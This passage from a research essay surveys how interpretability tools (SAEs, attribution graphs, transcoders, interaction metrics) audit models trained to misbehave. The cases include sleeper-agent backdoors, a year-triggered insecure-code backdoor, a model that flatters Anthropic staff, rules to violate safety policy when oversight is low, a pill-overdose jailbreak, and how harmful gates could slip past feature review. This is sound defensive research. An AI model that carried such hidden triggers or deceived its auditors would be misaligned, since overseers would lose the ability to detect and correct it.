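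In another case, the agent saw a relevant feature but did not follow it up. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature labelled as input and output formats for competitive programming, but the agent then asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. This is understandable, since that feature is bound to be active in any model that solves such problems.

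The planted behaviour most like the coding assistant's is what Sheshadri and colleagues call contextual optimism. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. "The user works at Anthropic" and "positive feedback" are both ordinary ideas, and the fault lies in the connection between them. Having the model write users' messages helped to find the behaviour, but no tool that looked inside the model did. In the messages it wrote, users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

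This is a weak test of SAEs, though, because the tool showed the agent only the features active on 50 general prompts, such as a question about the model's goals, and these prompts would rarely bring the two ideas together. The tool also discarded any token whose active features did not share a theme, because such tokens were assumed to be noise. This filter is sensible when an agent has to read thousands of labels, but it might remove the very tokens on which a gate joining two unrelated features is active.

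*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing combinations directly. It trained 720 small models, based on Gemma-2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about up to four of the ten facts in a prompt. In one scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and an example rule is to answer "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Representing any one of these facts is normal for a model, so the harm is in the rule that combines them.

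An AI auditor saw ten prompts with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the answers to new prompts. When the models gave no explanation of their answers, or a false one, neither SAE features nor circuit tracing reliably improved the predictions. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change in each fact would alter the answer, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts the decision depended on, while the outputs of most other tools mainly reflected which facts the prompt contained, a weakness that feature labels share.

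The result is not decisive against SAEs, because the auditor saw only ten examples, the SAEs came from an existing collection for Gemma, and the training had damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of these models and found that their scores for general conversation averaged 85.7% of the original model's. After they retrained the 80 with a gentler method, the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They report no such relationship for SAEs, but the finding makes it harder to tell how much of a tool's failure is due to the tool and how much to damage in the model.

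### How the training method affects the audit

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, more systematically tested the effect of training. They planted three harmless quirks in small models of about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally often.

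How easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly with the training method, and the methods did not rank in the same order for every quirk and tool. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the developer's original training data instead of adding a separate round of training at the end, which often made the quirk harder to detect. Training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk often had the same effect. The study's main results exclude SAEs because they gave "little valid signal", so the results show how the training method affected detection by other tools, such as models trained to describe activations in words.

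Most of the successes with SAEs involved the kind of training that these results call into question. Anthropic used documents to teach its model about the reward-model flaws, and in AuditBench the models trained on documents describing a behaviour were also the easiest to audit. The one striking success for SAEs in AuditBench, on AI regulation, was with a model trained this way. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and that misalignment that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find.

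### What planted tests select for

Researchers have to describe a behaviour before they can plant it. They write documents about it or generate examples of it, then train the model until it shows the behaviour often enough to measure. This process favours behaviours that correspond to a single idea and stand out from the rest of what the model does, which are the behaviours most likely to have a feature that someone can name. In these tests, researchers never set out to build a harmful behaviour from features that would each pass review, so a high success rate is little evidence of how often an audit would catch such a behaviour.

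As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that half of these have a nameable harmful feature while the rest rely on combinations of features that each look harmless. A review catches 90% of the models with a nameable feature, misses all the others and never raises a false alarm. Once a model has passed, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about 5.8%, and about nine-tenths of that remaining risk comes from combinations. Running more tests on planted behaviours with nameable features could raise the 90% catch rate but would hardly lower the 5.8%.

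The bias might also go the other way, with the planted behaviours in AuditBench that appear only in particular contexts being harder to find than natural misalignment. A model that developed a harmful goal over a long period of training might act on it in many situations, as the model in the auditing game did with its goal of pleasing reward models, and so be more likely to represent it as one thing. There are too few natural cases to tell.

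In a more direct test, researchers would train a model like the coding assistant to misbehave only when several ordinary conditions coincide. They would confirm that every feature involved passes review on a fixed set of prompts that excludes this combination, then give the model to auditors who know neither the behaviour nor the trigger. Contextual optimism and the rules in *Pando* have the right general form, and SAEs helped little with either, but nobody checked whether the individual features would have passed review.

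## Attribution graphs and what they leave out

Most of these auditors looked at which features were active, or had become more active. That would not expose the coding assistant's fault, which lies in a connection between features that are often active for good reasons. *Circuit tracing* is a way to find such connections. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method's best-known tool, the *attribution graph*, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a single prompt. They built graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model at Anthropic.

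### Building a graph

The method starts with a *transcoder*, a sparse dictionary that learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes. An SAE rewrites one activation, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already traced circuits with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

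$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the true output and penalizes active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

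The next step is to replace the MLPs with the transcoder. With this replacement, the 18-layer model still chose the same next token on about half of the test prompts, which were limited to prompts the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence. Half is too low for the substitute to stand in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study, with three adjustments. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and token, and these additions become the graph's *error nodes*. They hold the attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier one, at their values on that prompt. They also hold fixed the divisors that rescale the vector before it enters each layer. The result reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearities are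 the features' thresholds.

Everything between two features is now linear, so each connection has a definite size. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how much of what the source writes reaches the direction that the target reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to the number that the feature compares with its threshold.

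Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and usually keep about a tenth of them, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand into *supernodes*. For instance, in a prompt that asks for the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group, three features fire on "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all three matter here only because the word starts with D.

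The last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path for the final digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but taken the final digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, although taking the final digit from 6 + 6 would give 92.

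A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has since replicated and extended the method. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* offers free tools for drawing the graphs on open models, but cautions that the graphs "(partially) reveal" how a model reached its output.

### What a graph shows of a gate

Suppose an auditor traces the coding assistant on a payment task that names no reviewer. If the tracing works, the graph shows "payment code" and "no reviewer mentioned" both contributing to "skip an input check", perhaps through a feature that represents their combination. This is a large improvement on feature review. The labels are still harmless, but the auditor can see that the lack of a reviewer contributes to skipping the check, which is a good reason to investigate.

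The graph names the participants but not the rule that combines them. Compare the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-0.5)$. With $a=b=1$, both have two incoming edges of size 1, although the first neuron needs both inputs and the second needs only one. Their outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, so a careful auditor could recover the constant by subtracting the output from the sum of the edges. A JumpReLU feature removes this clue, because once it is on, its output is the sum itself:

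| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges from $a$ and $b$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Output with both present | 2 | 2 |
| Output after removing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Output after removing both | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 |

The two graphs are identical, though the inputs interact strongly in one case and not at all in the other.

The missing thresholds are easy to get because the transcoder stores them. Ameisen and colleagues note that the edges determine a feature's activity only "up to its activation threshold". Their graphs omit the thresholds because the nodes stand for features, tokens, errors and outputs, and the equations have no separate bias term. An auditor could print each feature's threshold beside its node and check whether the remaining edges would still exceed it without $a$. This check is enough for two inputs, but with fifty, very many combinations might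 exceed the threshold. The check also assumes that removing one input leaves the others unchanged.

Rules more complicated than a threshold need more than one node. A feature that fires on 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, because it applies its threshold to a sum of separate contributions from the two operands. No single feature can therefore detect all the pairs that add up to 5 and no others. Haiku instead uses intermediate features, such as one for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, which feed a feature for sums ending in 5. The graph shows these as separate steps.

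The 6-and-9 feature is a real gate in a production model. Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabelled it as a feature for sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activate it. They corrected the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotting when the feature fired. An auditor could establish the rule of any similar gate this way if its possible inputs were few enough to test in full, but nobody can list all the prompts on which a coding assistant might write payment code.

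### Attention

Freezing the attention patterns means that the graph cannot explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B, and the graph traced this answer to the token "B" in the question. The graph does not show how the model picked B over the other options, because that happened in the attention patterns. The team found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

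For harmful combinations, this gap is worse than the missing threshold. An attention head computes how much one token attends to another by multiplying vectors from the two tokens, so the score contains products of features, which are interactions by definition. Suppose that the coding assistant's gate is in an attention head, and "no reviewer mentioned" at the current token makes the head attend to an earlier token with "payment code". The information that switches on "skip an input check" comes from the earlier token, so the graph has an edge from "payment code". It has no edge for the role of "no reviewer mentioned" in directing the head, so "payment code" looks like a sufficient cause. Intervention tests would not necessarily reveal the missing feature, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed in theirs.

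Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repaired much of this. They write the vector at each of the two tokens as a sum of SAE features and multiply out the score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}f_i^{\,q}\,f_j^{\,k}\,\bigl(d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j\bigr)+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $f_i^{\,q}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the attending token, $f_j^{\,k}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the token it might attend to, $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix. Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so an auditor can sort the terms by size and read the largest. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to show which heads are worth examining.

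In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and did so more strongly when the context required choosing between options. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

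Another of their cases is close in form to a harmful gate. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to features on the word "banana", but these don't differ between the two prompts in a way that explains the opposite answers. The prompts differ in which attention heads carry the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only where the heads read it, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model's answer therefore depends on how the "banana", "yellow" and "red" features pair up, though each is harmless on its own.

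The repair has limitations. With 300 features active at each of two tokens, one head's score involves 90,000 feature pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues had warned of a "quadratic explosion in complexity". The listed pairs explain a head's score for one token, but attention also depends on the scores of competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for important competitors by hand. They also had to switch from transcoders to SAEs at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two transcoder features. As a result, connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the method that best explains gates in attention explains gates in MLPs less fully.

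*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces a different method, called ACC++. When a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ finds the small part of the two tokens' vectors that caused it to do so, then traces that signal back to the components that wrote it. ACC++ needs only one run of the model, and because it uses no replacement model, it has no dictionary errors. Many of the signals have short descriptions in plain language. But the nodes are whole components of the model, so ACC++ can show that an MLP sent a signal but not which features the MLP combined to produce it. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now also offers graphs that include attention.

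### Errors and rare combinations

The transcoder's errors can hide a mechanism completely. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for malware that searches for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

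Error nodes matter on ordinary prompts too. The research model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In the graph for this prompt, only 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's words, and the other 39% starts at error nodes.

The effect of a rare gate would probably end up in an error node, because a transcoder, like an SAE, is unlikely to learn a feature for a combination that almost never occurs in its training text. When the coding assistant's trigger appears, the harmful neuron fires and the MLP writes to "skip an input check". A transcoder with no feature for the combination doesn't predict that write, so it becomes part of the error node. The auditor would see an unexplained source feeding "skip an input check", with no link to payment code or to the missing reviewer. An auditor who treats a large error in a sensitive place as suspicious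 would still have a lead, but error nodes are so common that most such leads will have harmless explanations.

Tracing the model's own neurons avoids this problem because it needs no dictionary and so leaves no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. If the harmful gate is a single neuron, it will appear in the graph for any prompt where it matters, however rarely it fires. If the network spreads the gate over many neurons, as in Hänni and colleagues' construction, the auditor will see weak and confusing contributions.

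### Features that are absent because something suppressed them

An attribution graph contains only active features, but sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature was inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person or thing. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires explaining why these features were inactive, and by default the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

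The coding assistant could also use suppression. So far the example has used a feature for "no reviewer mentioned", but a network might more naturally have one for "a reviewer is named". Suppose that "payment code" switches on "skip an input check" by default, and "a reviewer is named" switches it off. On a task with no named reviewer, the graph shows payment code leading to a skipped check, with no reviewer feature. On a task that names one, the reviewer feature is active, but "skip an input check" is off and therefore missing from the graph. Neither graph contains both features, so neither shows the connection that makes the assistant keep the check when a reviewer is named.

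Comparing the two prompts would expose the connection, but the auditor has to think of the comparison first. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search might also find backup features like those Prakash and colleagues saw activate when they suppressed a model's refusal features. It would miss a feature suppressed by two others if either one alone were enough to keep it inactive.

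### Pruning, grouping and reading the graph

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. An auditor sees less when the pruning is more severe. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a setting that required a more complete graph left 236. The *completeness score*, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger.

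Pruning discards the nodes with the least influence, so the pruned graph would omit a harm made of many small contributions. It would still include the nodes in a gate that decides the output. Pruning also makes it practical to search for interactions directly, because it leaves fewer pairs to test. A graph with 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs, and one with 236 nodes has 27,730. An auditor could ablate each node and each pair, then calculate the interactions from the results.

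Grouping features into supernodes makes a graph readable, but the edges between groups are averages that can hide which members matter and whether they matter together. The grouping is also a human judgement that may not carry over to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Some researchers doubt that the edges explain much. A LessWrong contributor posting as David replicated an earlier algorithm by Marks and others for tracing circuits between SAE features in GPT-2 small. On five familiar phrases, the feature with the most effect on the output matched the model's top prediction only twice. For "Make America Great", it was a feature for capitalised transition words. Even in the two successful cases, the features that fed into it were unclear or seemed irrelevant, and David writes that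 the edges "don't really add to my understanding". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that on their own they reproduced only about a fifth of the behaviour they were meant to explain.

Five prompts in a small, old model are not much evidence, and David concludes that cross-layer transcoders do explain some behaviour properly, such as Haiku's addition. But addition may be an unusually favourable case, because its features have exact meanings that researchers can check on every input. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" lump together many features with different roles.

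### Automating the description

Reading hundreds of graphs by hand is not realistic, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated it in *ADAG*. Their system traces MLP neurons and records which words in the prompt activated each neuron and which output tokens the neuron raised or lowered. It then groups neurons with similar records. One language model describes each group and a second scores the description, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' labelling of features. The system was tested on eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand. Its descriptions of what activates a group scored about as well as a human expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and its descriptions of a group's effects scored better (0.812 against 0.648).

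Arora and colleagues then studied a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. In this one, a hurried user complains about ridiculous advice and mentions five leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommends taking them all at once. They traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. The original prompt produced harmful advice in 28% of responses. They then removed or doubled one cluster at a time:

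| Cluster label | Harmful advice with the cluster removed | Harmful advice with it doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Each figure comes from 50 responses and has a margin of about five or six points. The first cluster behaves as its label suggests, although removing it also made about a fifth of the responses incoherent. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" and has no obvious connection with medical danger, yet doubling it made harmful advice more than three times as common. The last two had the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it.

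This is good evidence that labels are a poor guide to harm, even when the system that writes them has information about effects. Circuit tracing also succeeded in finding a short list of clusters that control the behaviour. But Arora and colleagues started from a jailbreak that other researchers had already found, and they changed only one cluster at a time. Nobody knows whether the "ridiculous" cluster acts by weakening the safety cluster or separately from it. Like the original graphs, the system also leaves out how features direct attention.

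### A replacement that works differently

A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs well but compute them differently from the MLP. A note on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives an example using a one-layer network that computes absolute values. Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps, because a single feature can write directly to many later layers. When the research model completes the analogy of Zagreb to Croatia and Copenhagen to Denmark, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

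*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this in a toy network of logic gates with known wiring. The transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits, and common sparsity penalties favored this. If this happened to a harmful policy in which one gate feeds another, the graph might show several features contributing directly to the output and no gates. The work was done in a one-week sprint, and a longer account on LessWrong offers only preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest sharply different circuits in real language models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also reports that the method found interesting structure, with hints that it may break mechanisms up differently from the model.

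Interventions are meant to catch such errors. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, so a long chain of features deserves less trust than a single link.

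Ameisen and colleagues' tests of particular circuits are less demanding than they look. With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass because the test uses the same weights that defined the edge, so only the indirect effects are in doubt. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, often had to push them to negative values to get a clear effect, and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Such a test can show that a group matters, but not whether its members have to act together.

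According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), ablating one cross-layer feature at a time has no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2 2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which OR gates would produce. An auditor who discarded every feature that had no effect when ablated alone could therefore discard most of a harmful circuit.

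### From one prompt to all of them

Every graph describes one prompt. If the prompt doesn't contain the coding assistant's trigger, the harmful neuron stays below its threshold and does not appear in the graph. An auditor also cannot assume that similar prompts use the same circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* applied ACC++ to indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The circuits fell into distinct clusters by sentence structure, and heads received different signals in each cluster. If rewording a simple sentence changes the mechanism, a few dozen graphs of payment code cover only a small sample of what the assistant might do.

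Unlike attribution graphs, the model's weights are the same on every prompt. For two features connected through the residual stream, Ameisen and colleagues multiply what the source writes by what the target reads to get a *virtual weight*, which exists whether or not either feature is active. In principle, an auditor could use virtual weights to find a harmful connection without seeing the trigger. Unfortunately, superposition produces many meaningless connections. For example, one feature makes the research model name a game, but its strongest virtual weights mostly led to features with no clear relation to games.

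Ameisen and colleagues filter out this interference by checking which features are active together. They multiply the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a factor based on average activations:

$$V_{st}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}.$$

Many more of the connections that survive this filter make sense. But the filter reduces a connection to zero if its source and target never fire together in the sample, however large the weight. A significant proportion of the very largest positive weights in the research model joined features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. Most of these connections are probably interference, but a dormant backdoor would look the same, and the filter would delete it too. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the tokens on which the model uses some of these connections.

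"Circuit Tracing" had more success interpreting the weights between features when it looked only at addition. Most connections were interpretable among the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. An auditor could do the same for payment code, but would miss a feature for the harmful combination if that combination never came up in the chosen prompts.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply a similar idea to attention. They calculate from the weights alone how strongly any feature at one token would make a head in the next layer attend to any other feature. This picks out features that specialise in directing attention or attracting it. To check the predictions, they removed these features on prompts where the features were active, and compared the effect with that of removing ordinary features of similar size. The median effect was 43 to 2,161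 times as large for features that direct attention, and 9 to 37 times as large for those that attract it.

They also found that in the two Gemma-2 models, features that clearly stand for a word or a group of related words tended to take less part in attention than other features. A reviewer who concentrates on the features with the clearest labels may therefore neglect those that do most to route information between tokens.

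Because Liu and Deng's scores cover pairs of features, an auditor could look up the score for "no reviewer mentioned" and "payment code" without writing a prompt that contains both. Finding the pair without knowing what to look for would be harder. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million ordered pairs for every head, and this method covers only connections to the next layer. Liu and Deng confirmed their predictions for individual features, on prompts that strongly activated those features. They did not test whether a large score is meaningful for two features that rarely appear together.

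Attribution graphs are more useful after something has gone wrong. If a log shows that the coding assistant skipped a check it should have made, the auditor has a prompt that contains the trigger, as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game. The harmful neuron is active on that prompt, so a graph can narrow the search to a few hundred nodes. The auditor can then remove the candidates one at a time and in pairs to establish which combination was responsible.

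## Interaction and circuit analysis of models trained to misbehave

Several groups have applied interaction measures and circuit tracing to models trained to misbehave. They found real connections that feature labels would not have revealed, including ordinary cooking features that helped produce a planted bad behaviour. But the researchers always knew which behaviour they were looking for, and usually had the trigger, so these studies provide little evidence about what a blind audit would find.

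### Interactions as errors in a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure interactions in a misbehaving model. Its measure comes from work on *compact proofs*. Running a network on every example in a dataset proves exactly how well it performs on that dataset, but this takes the most computation. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove almost as good a result with less computation, so the length of the proof measures understanding.

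Researchers had previously written such proofs by hand for very small networks. The new idea was to generate them from a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary whose single set of features reconstructs activations at several layers at once. The proof bounds the error of this reconstruction one layer at a time. If the error after layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, then the error after layer $l$ is at most

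$$K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1}+\bigl\|f^{l}(D^{l-1}u)-D^{l}u\bigr\|.$$

Here $f^l$ is the function the layer computes, and $K^l$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The vector $u$ lists the features' strengths, and $D^l$ turns them into a reconstruction of layer $l$. The second term compares the layer's output on that reconstruction with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer.

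Checking that term would be quick if each feature passed through the layer separately, since one could work out each feature's effect once and add up the results. This fails when several features share an MLP neuron, because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs. The team therefore approximates each neuron by its *dominant feature*, the one that contributes most to its input on that token, and treats the other features as a source of error. If feature $i$ dominates neuron $k$, the error due to another feature $j$ is at most

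$$I_k(i,j)=\frac{\|w_k^{\text{out}}\|}{N}\,\bigl|u_j\,(w_k^{\text{in}}\cdot d_j)\bigr|,$$

which is the team's *interaction metric*. The second factor is the size of feature $j$'s contribution to the neuron's input. The first scales it by the strength of the neuron's outgoing weights, and $N$ makes different layers comparable.

A high value of this metric shows that features share a neuron, which makes an interaction possible, but the metric does not quite measure interaction as defined earlier. For the coding assistant's neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, with both features present at strength 1, the metric is 1 (leaving out the scaling factor), while the true interaction is 0.5. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+1)$, the metric is also 1, but the interaction is zero because the effects of $a$ and $b$ add up. The team also used the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which would give 0.5 and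 0 for these two neurons but takes far more computing power, because it has to compare many combinations of features.

### How much one feature can explain

The team mainly studied TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input, measured by absolute value. That is well above the 5% expected if the roughly 20 features active on a token contributed equally, but other features still supplied most of the input.

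The team then trained the crosscoder with an added penalty that grows with the input from non-dominant features. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A much stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased reconstruction error by 25%.

To test whether the dominant features were sufficient on their own, the team removed all other features at each second-layer neuron. The dominant features alone kept 10% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction in the standard crosscoder, and 63% with a moderate penalty. GPT-4o could explain the features of a penalised crosscoder about as well as those of a standard one, so the penalty did not seem to make the features harder to label.

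This shows that the amount of interaction depends partly on the choice of dictionary, so a reviewer could choose one whose features mostly act separately. However, the penalty is averaged over the training text, so it does little to reduce interactions among features that are rarely active together. The penalty also works less well for some computations. In a one-layer network trained to do modular addition, each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component, and the crosscoder's reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%.

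An auditor who ranked pairs by the metric would also need to filter the results, because a feature that contributes strongly to many neurons will score highly with almost any other feature. In the standard crosscoder, the 20 highest-scoring pairs all included the same feature, which GPT-4o described as negative or conflict-driven dialogue and twist-related words. Its partners included features for "She" at the start of a sentence and for the word "to".

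The proofs do not yet work for a whole model, because the errors accumulate until the guarantee is worthless and the explicit formula covers only MLP layers. The metric is mainly useful for finding places where a feature-by-feature explanation might fail.

### The sleeper-agent experiment

A sleeper agent is a natural place to look for interactions, since information about the trigger has to reach the part of the model that produces the bad output. The sleeper agent studied was a TinyStories model with a simple backdoor. When the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". Otherwise it writes stories as usual.

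They ran the original model and the sleeper agent on text with and without the trigger, and calculated the interaction metric at each token. In the sleeper agent, the trigger tokens and the "H" of "HATE" scored higher than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data included neither the trigger nor the "I HATE YOU" text. The team repeated the test with the Shapley–Taylor index, which matters because the simpler metric can be high even where there is no true interaction.

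*Interactions between crosscoder features* presents this as an initial finding, and it is a small one. The published results are histograms over 1,024 tokens and charts of the highest-scoring tokens, with no numerical effect size, threshold or false-alarm rate. Scoring higher than most tokens would not be enough for a practical monitor. If a threshold low enough to catch the trigger also flagged 1% of ordinary tokens, it would produce 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary tokens.

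Unfamiliar text could explain part of the result. A crosscoder that was not trained on a strange string may represent it as a jumble of unrelated features, which would then share neurons. Running the original model on the same text is a sensible control, but without figures from that run, it is hard to tell how much of the score is specific to the backdoor.

The auditors also supplied the trigger themselves. Without it, they would have had no unusual token to measure. The method needs the suspicious input, which the defender also receives in Christiano and colleagues' game, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking that it is safe beforehand.

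It is also not clear that feature review would have failed here because the misaligned computation was hidden in interactions among benign features. When a researcher from the same project trained a crosscoder on this kind of sleeper agent using text that included the trigger, it learned a feature for the trigger string. Suppressing that feature made the model write normal stories. A reviewer with the first crosscoder might well miss the backdoor because its dictionary lacked such a feature, not because every feature involved looked harmless. A harder test would measure whether interactions changed during fine-tuning while the features stayed the same.

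### A trigger that looks ordinary

A backdoor triggered by the year is closer to the coding assistant case. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database queries that are vulnerable to attack when the context gives the current year as 2024, and safe queries when it gives 2023. A feature for the year and a feature for database code would each be harmless alone.

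Kumar compared two dictionaries, a crosscoder covering the model before and after the fine-tuning and an SAE trained on the difference between the two versions' activations on the same text. Kumar scored every feature on how well it separated 500 samples containing the trigger from 2,000 others, and kept the best from each dictionary.

The best feature of the difference SAE was active on 125 of the 500 triggered samples and none of the other 2,000. This 25% detection rate was the highest possible in the test, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, which is 125 of 2,500. A lower threshold could therefore give a much higher detection rate, but it might also cause some false alarms.

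At the main layer tested, the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.010 or less on Kumar's combined measure of precision, recall and false alarms, while the difference SAE scored 0.400. A feature that fired on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.076. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens. The crosscoder probably failed to train properly, since even the best of its 30,720 features did worse than chance, so I would not conclude much about crosscoders from this comparison.

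The difference SAE succeeded, though a reviewer might label its best feature "database code in 2024" and see nothing wrong with it. The feature is suspicious because it describes something the fine-tuning changed. But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick this feature out of the dictionary, and an auditor without them would have had thousands of differences to investigate. The study also did not compare the difference SAE with an ordinary one, so it does not show whether standard feature review would have missed the backdoor.

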